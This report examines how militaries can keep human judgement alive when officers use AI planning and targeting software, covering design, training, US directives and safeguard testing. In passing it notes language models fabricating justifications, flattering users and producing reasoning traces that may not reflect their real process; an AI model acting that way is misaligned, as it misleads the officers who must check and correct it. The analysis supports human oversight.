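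Comparing busy and quiet days in the same headquarters is safer than comparing the headquarters before and after it gets the software. The people and tools stay the same from day to day, whereas the "before" may be peacetime and the "after" a war. Busy days may also bring more urgent targets, so the comparison should cover only fixed ones. If average review times and rejection rates hold steady as the list grows from 20 targets to 200, the advocates have a strong case. If both fall, the extra decisions are using up the time for judgement. A headquarters could publish these averages without identifying any target.

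The Minab strike investigators may already have some of this information. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give their final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion, according to The Straits Times. The committee would learn how long anyone spent on the school's file only if the investigators had asked.

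## What training, design and rules can protect

Logs can show that officers have stopped checking, but only after the orders have gone out. To keep officers checking, soldiers, researchers and lawyers have proposed changes to the sequence of work, the screen design, the approval procedure, training and the rules. These changes protect against different failures. A pause before approval may stop a commander from accepting a bad plan, but it can't restore a good plan that the software discarded, a loss Talbert calls the triage trap.

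### Planning before consulting the software

One of the easiest changes is to have the staff plan before anyone opens the planning tool. They write down the problem and what would count as success, and sketch two or three ways to cross the river. The officers then have their own ideas when they see the software's plan, so they are less likely to anchor on it. They can also compare their sketches with the software's list of options, and if they drew a southern crossing and the list has none, someone will probably ask why.

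This costs time. An hour is affordable for a brigade with 24 hours to plan, but probably not for a commander with forty minutes.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested a version of this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a program that was sometimes wrong. Some saw its advice and an explanation at once, while others had to answer first, wait, or ask for the advice. These requirements reduced how often people accepted wrong advice, but people liked the most effective designs least. The approach can work, but choosing ingredients is very different from planning a river crossing, and a staff that dislikes a procedure will look for ways around it.

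Human sketches can also be too similar. If the colonel speaks first, the staff may sketch three versions of his idea. Planners can avoid this by sketching separately for ten minutes before they meet.

Officers given a free choice may consult a model before doing their own analysis. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, describe four exercises at the Marine Command and Staff College in which a small number of students had access to a language model. The students used it most in mission analysis, when planners collect ideas before sorting them, and Chapa and Cantu think its value is clearest there. But a staff also works out what the problem is during mission analysis, so consulting a model then can influence how they frame it. Chapa and Cantu recommend that planners compare their own analysis with the machine's, which could help avoid this because planners would need to produce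 their own analysis first.

### Changing what the screen shows

A screen can also show what the software removed. A program that searches all 26,244 combinations of site, hour and battalion role for the river crossing has too many rejected plans to display individually, but it can group them by the rule that eliminated them. One line would cover the southern ford: "8,748 plans removed because a three-year-old survey found the ford too deep for vehicles." A commander who has just read the scout's report that the ford is dry would see the conflict at once.

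A list of the plans that the software removed is quick to read if it has five lines. If it has five hundred, reading it takes a long time, and somebody has to decide which lines come first. The list also can't include plans that the software never generated. If nobody entered the fact that the enemy could open a dam upstream, the software won't have generated any plans for a flood, so none will appear on the list.

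Talbert wants doctrine to specify when software must show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or explicit uncertainty, even if this slows the work. The map might show "one battery or two" instead of a single symbol for the reports from the wood by the northern site. He considers this as important as adding checks before approval, because those checks only help people judge what is already on the screen. But developers could satisfy such a rule with token alternatives, such as two absurd plans listed beside one serious one. Human staffs can do the same to their commanders.

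Talbert also proposes hiding the software's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement. The score then can't anchor that judgement, but the recommendation still can, because the analyst sees which building the software has picked. In a stricter version, the analyst would see only the picture and say what it contains. Doing this for every picture would waste much of the software's help, so a headquarters might do it for a random sample. An analyst with too many pictures may also want to start with the ones the software is least sure about, which is harder when the scores are hidden.

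His simplest suggestion is to make questioning a target as easy as approving it, because approval becomes the default if it takes one click and questioning takes five. He also wants the underlying evidence close at hand.

Better interface design doesn't change how overriding the software affects an officer's career. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, point out that an officer who wrongly overrides the software will take the blame personally, while one who follows bad advice can blame the software. They also cite an anonymous Israeli source who said that targeting staff felt "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". A commander who wants people to use the question button therefore has to give them credit for justified rejections.

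### Separating the people and the evidence

Talbert recommends that, where resources permit, one person should find a target with the software and another should authorise the strike. American forces already do roughly this for targets that appear during an operation. The benefit depends on whether the two people make different mistakes. Suppose 50 proposed targets are wrong, and the analyst and the commander each miss one wrong target in five. The analyst passes ten of them. If the commander's mistakes are independent of the analyst's, the commander approves two of those ten. But if both rely on the same outdated database, the commander may approve all ten.

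The Minab school is a warning about that second case, because extra reviewers help little if they all read the same old record. Separate sources of evidence may be more useful than separate reviewers. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of armed conflict, asks for systems that let users check an output against another source of information. In its view, an officer who relies only on one system's output to decide whether a target is lawful is unlikely to meet the legal duty to assess all available information.

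Getting a second source takes time, and there may not be one. Small units may not have a second officer to spare, and Talbert suggests that they instead take a short break or have someone verify the target again.

He would also require whoever authorises a strike to explain in one sentence why this target meets the criteria at this moment, and to pause if they can't. Such an explanation can expose confused thinking but not false information. At Minab, "It is a naval base on the target list" would have sounded reasonable. A more useful question would be "What is our newest evidence, and how old is it?" In planning, a commander could explain why the chosen plan is better than the best alternative, which at least requires naming an alternative.

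Writing a sentence takes perhaps a minute, so writing one for each of 240 daily approvals would take four hours. Tired officers will start to paste in yesterday's sentence or ask a language model to write one. Talbert himself expects people to find workarounds under pressure and warns that ritual compliance can weaken the judgement these measures are meant to protect.

### Explanations can persuade people of wrong answers

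Many officers would like software to explain its recommendations, and explanations may reduce unjustified rejection. In the Israeli targeting experiment, more detailed information closed the gap between officers' trust in human and machine sources. But people may approve more strikes either because the details help them judge or because a detailed case sounds more convincing.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. When the AI explained its answers, people were more likely to accept them, whether correct or not. CSET similarly warns that language models can fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept wrong recommendations.

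Such an explanation can still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong recommendation doesn't do too much harm. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 850 are right. Without explanations, officers accept 70 per cent of the right ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90 per cent and 60 per cent, which means 170 more right recommendations and 45 more wrong ones. The explanations do more harm than good overall if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than about 3.8 times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. They may well be worth having for a supply schedule, but they probably aren't for a list of buildings to bomb.

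An explanation of an automated plan helps most when it gives an officer something to check. If the plan includes a night river crossing, the officer can compare the date of the river survey with a scout's report, but can check much less in a fluent paragraph about why the crossing is sound.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend preserving reasoning traces, the intermediate text that some language models write before giving an answer. These traces could help investigators find where a recommendation went wrong. They are less useful to an officer with only ten minutes, because a trace can be long and may not reflect what produced the answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways therefore suggest that the Pentagon buy only systems that produce faithful, readable traces. This would work only if developers can show that a trace is faithful.

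### Software as a critic of the staff's plan

Officers can also use a language model to look for weaknesses in a plan they have written, as the executive officer did at Fort Polk by having one generate awkward questions. The model's mistakes then do less harm, because a bad objection wastes only a few minutes, whereas a bad assumption in a plan can strand a battalion. The officers also keep the knowledge they gained by writing the plan, which Wilcox and Metcalf consider essential when a plan has to change.

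Suppose the model produces 20 objections, three of which matter, and the staff needs five minutes to check each one. The staff then spends 100 minutes finding three real weaknesses. That is worthwhile in a 24-hour planning period but not if the order is due in two hours.

The main danger is that the staff will treat a lack of objections from the model as proof that the plan is sound. A model may share the staff's blind spots, as Donovan did when it failed to mention Taiwan. It may also tell officers what they want to hear, which Rosen and Anderson-Samways list as a failure mode. Asking "Is this plan good?" invites that kind of answer. It is probably better to tell the model that the plan has failed and ask for ten different ways that could have happened. Someone other than the plan's author should then decide which answers deserve discussion, because authors tend to defend their work.

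### Training people to find mistakes

The Marine students were keen to try the language model, but most had little experience and struggled to get useful results, so they soon became frustrated. Chapa and Cantu recommend a structured introduction, practice on realistic scenarios and coaching from colleagues.

They also found that students used the model more outside their own speciality. An Army artillery officer turned to it eagerly when he had to act as a supply or information planner. It could teach him the basics of those jobs, but he knew too little about them to reliably notice a wrong fuel figure. A headquarters that lets officers use the model outside their speciality should have a specialist check the result.

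Chapa and Cantu want planning teams to use AI at set checkpoints, including mission analysis, the comparison of courses of action and risk assessment. That would prevent a team from ignoring the tool, but it would also create more occasions to defer to it. Their evidence comes from surveys and the vendor's usage figures, which show when students used the model but not whether their plans improved.

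Training could put more emphasis on making the tools fail. In an exercise, instructors can give the software misleading inputs, such as decoys, an old survey or two copies of the same drone sighting, and see whether the staff notices. Officers then learn what a failure looks like in a setting where it does no harm.

Instructors can also plant mistakes in daily work. If a tool makes a serious mistake in 2 per cent of its recommendations, an officer who checks 50 a week will see one on average. Planting four more a week would raise that to five, giving her more reason to keep looking and showing her commander how many of the planted ones she catches. Airport security similarly inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans. Officers would spend some of their time on false problems, and somebody would have to make sure that no planted mistake reaches a unit in the field.

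### Keeping the skill to plan without software

An officer who rarely plans by hand may gradually lose the ability to judge a plan. Psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), using industrial control rooms and similar work. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people the rest, including taking over when the automation fails. But skills fade without practice, and failures tend to happen in unusual conditions that demand more skill than normal work. In a headquarters, an officer who has approved software's plans for two years might have to write one by hand when the network fails and the enemy does something unexpected.

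Recent evidence from medicine suggests that even experienced people can get worse at a task within months of receiving AI help with it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find polyps during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Spotting polyps is also more like an image analyst's work than a brigade planner's.

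Practice without the network could protect a staff's ability to plan unaided. A brigade might plan every fourth exercise with maps and pencils, though this would be slower and take time away from learning the automated tools. The drill should start without warning so that the staff can't print everything it needs beforehand. Afterwards, the commander should know how long an unaided plan takes and which staff sections can no longer produce their part.

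Practice also matters for junior officers who never had the skill. They could do the routine analysis by hand during training and use software afterwards, much as children learn arithmetic before they get calculators. They would not need to calculate every march table by hand throughout their careers. A staff could reasonably let some clerical skills go, but it needs to keep the skills that let it notice a bad plan or write a workable one under pressure.

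### What the American rules cover

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. Critics think decision support falls outside the directive because it covers only weapon systems. Unlike a missile that can pick its own target, a program that ranks buildings as targets for a commander to approve usually isn't a weapon system, but both can lead to an attack on the wrong building.

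The directive puts conditions on autonomous weapons but doesn't require a person to approve each of their attacks. Officials sometimes describe it as a stronger protection. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said the directive maintains that a human operator has always been in the loop when forces use autonomous capabilities.

The rules are also changing. On 5 June 2026, President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The stated aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) worried that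 a rapid revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. In late July, before the 90 days ended on 3 September, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and argued for tighter definitions instead of a complete rewrite.

Others want a broader directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls for treating the software that links sensors, decisions and weapons as a weapon system in its own right. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would add decision support to the directive, have lawyers review such systems as a "means or method of warfare", and require a careful human review of every AI-generated target at every stage. For 1,000 targets and five stages, that means 5,000 reviews, or 833 hours at ten minutes each, so the rule would either slow the campaign or require many more reviewers.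 A legal review examines only one version of a program, which the vendor may replace a month later.

Targeting doctrine has moved in the other direction. A revision approved in April 2026 has a chapter on the future that envisages AI initiating actions and humans monitoring them, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. That corresponds roughly to the automation scale's level 6, at which a person can object to an action, and level 7, at which they learn of it afterwards. The Pentagon says that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't supply them.

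### Rules on paper and in practice

Even good rules need people to apply them. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo setting out six tenets of responsible AI, including oversight, verification and monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, reported on ten AI projects out of more than 300. They included tools for identifying targets and improving tactical decisions.

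KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most of the ten officials had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, and that some projects were at an early stage. But four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the product continuously after deployment. The office that helps teach these guidelines had filled three of its ten approved posts. Ten projects are too few to generalize from to the whole department, but the staffing figure applies to all of it.

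That shortage matters for the measures that CSET recommended in 2025. CSET wants commanders to decide when and where their units may use a decision-support system, and to prepare people to adjust its settings as conditions and acceptable risks change. Operators should train on the system's limits, and those involved in lethal operations should pass an examination. Units should recertify regularly and share performance data with analysts and testers. Each unit should also have a responsible AI officer, who would record software flaws and user mistakes as safety officers record accidents.

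These are sensible practices, and the armed forces already use similar ones for aircraft and weapons. They would probably have helped with the confusion over Maven's role in checking old intelligence, because an examination could include a question on which warnings the system gives. But the department has filled only three of ten posts at the centre, so it may struggle to find a qualified officer for every unit. It may instead give the title to captains who already have several other duties.

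In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress directed the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, according to LawAI. Its value for planning will depend on what it measures, because a model could pass tests of accuracy and security and still offer a commander three versions of the same northern attack.

### International commitments and meaningful human control

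The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of governments have endorsed it. One clause says states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limits, so they can make judgements that fit the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration isn't legally binding, and this clause deals only with how people treat the advice they see. An army could follow it fully and still use software that omits good options.

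The ICRC starts from existing law, under which people must make the legal determinations, such as whether the expected civilian harm from an attack would be excessive, and remain responsible for them. It therefore wants users to be able to understand and challenge a system's outputs and to have enough time to deliberate. It notes that slowing down, which the US Army has called "tactical patience", is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties. It also warns about systems that merge several steps into one recommendation, because the officer then has to make a single decision about whether to trust the system instead of several smaller decisions that people could check separately.

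Amoroso and colleagues go further by extending "meaningful human control" to decision-support systems. The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it distinguishes real control from merely signing off on a decision. Under their standard, which they call extended meaningful human control, people must be able to assess whether the software's description of the situation is accurate, form well-informed judgements about its recommendations, estimate the real effects of acting on them, and filter its advice.

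To achieve this, they propose interfaces that slow down high-stakes decisions, clear responsibilities from design to use, and training in "reflective skepticism". They would prefer a binding treaty, but since relations between the great powers make that unlikely, they suggest first putting the standard into national doctrine and military manuals.

This definition requires much more of a headquarters than having a person approve each decision, but it mainly concerns the software's outputs. A commander could verify the picture, understand both recommended crossings and predict their effects, and still never learn about the southern ford. Amoroso and colleagues recognise the psychological side of this problem, citing Daniel Kahneman's finding that people tend to treat the information in front of them as all there is. Their standard would be stronger if it also required that people be able to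 find out which alternatives the software removed.

### When delay costs lives

Soldiers under fire have good reason to object to these added checks. Suppose an enemy battery is shelling the brigade's bridge and usually moves six minutes after its first shot. Locating it takes one minute and the brigade's return fire takes another to arrive, which leaves four minutes to decide. That is enough time for a 90-second check by a second officer. If the second officer also has to find another source and write down a reason, the check takes five minutes in total, and the battery will escape and shell the bridge again from somewhere else. The safeguard will have contributed to the deaths of the soldiers killed in that second attack, although nobody will record it as a cause.

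Talbert accepts this and would relax some of his measures for missile defence and drone swarms. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026) puts more weight on speed. Annett, a research fellow at the National Defense University, argues that human authority should shift with the tempo of a fight and the risk of escalation. A person would approve each action when the commitment is serious. When speed matters more, software would act under supervision, and people would also set its thresholds and purposes. She wants limits built into the software because occasional outside reviews can't keep up with it.

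This seems right for the battery, but the proposal is much harder to apply when a decision is urgent and could also escalate the conflict, such as how to respond to a missile that may be heading for a government's command centre. The urgency is a reason to let the software act, but the risk of escalation is a reason to wait for a person. Annett doesn't explain which should take priority, and she presents no tests of her proposal.

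In nuclear early warning, Amoroso and colleagues question whether faster software would save time. A missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to arrive, and advocates hope that quicker detection will leave leaders more of that time. But a system with an excellent average record can still make a rare mistake, perhaps one that no person would make, and its reasoning may be hard to follow, so someone has to check its warnings. If software detects a launch three minutes sooner but its warning takes five minutes longer to verify than one from existing sensors, leaders lose two minutes. The argument depends on this extra checking time, because crews also have to verify warnings from older equipment. If the software's warnings were just as easy to check, leaders would keep the three minutes.

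Before the crossing, while there is time to think, the commander can decide which areas are off limits, how certain a battery's location must be, and when the artillery may fire without asking again. Quick decisions during the crossing then follow these rules. They should expire, perhaps after a day, because refugees may since have moved into a wood that was empty when the commander approved the rules.

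### Testing whether a safeguard works

A safeguard can look effective simply because it makes people reject more of everything. A test therefore has to include good recommendations as well as planted mistakes. In an exercise, organisers could assign shifts at random to the usual procedure, a written reason, or a check against a second source. The results here are invented:

| Procedure | Bad targets rejected | Good targets rejected | d′ |
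|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 40% | 10% | 1.0 |
| Written reason | 60% | 25% | 0.9 |
| Second source | 70% | 12% | 1.7 |

The last column uses a formula that psychologists developed to measure how well people tell two things apart:

d′ = z(share of bad targets rejected) − z(share of good targets rejected)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. If officers reject good and bad targets equally often, d′ is 0. Here, with the written reason, officers catch 50 per cent more bad targets than under the usual procedure, but only because they are more reluctant to approve any target, not because they are better at recognising bad ones. A commander who wants officers to be more reluctant can ask for that directly, without requiring written reasons. The second source does improve their ability to tell good targets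 from bad.

In another group of shifts, officers should pause for as long as the safeguard takes, but without a form to fill in. If the pause works equally well, the benefit comes from the extra time rather than the form. To detect a rise from 40 to 60 per cent in the share of bad targets rejected, the organisers would need about 100 planted mistakes under each procedure, and more if the same few officers review them all.

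The test should also reproduce the pressure of a real headquarters. Talbert doubts that any interface can protect judgement in a command that punishes hesitation, so the testers could tell half the shifts that their commander will judge them by the number of targets they process. If a safeguard works only for the other half, the commander has to change the incentives before buying new software.

Teams that pause before approving a plan still can't see the plans the software has discarded, so the effect of listing those plans needs a different test. The organisers could give some teams a list of options that omits the best crossing, and give other teams the same list with a line explaining why the software removed that crossing. They would then count how many teams in each group ask about the crossing and how many choose it.

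CSET's regular certification would be a good time to repeat these tests, because officers may be following a procedure only out of habit by its sixth month, even if it worked in the first week. If officers given a second source then catch only 45 per cent of planted mistakes, down from 70, the headquarters should find out whether they still open it.
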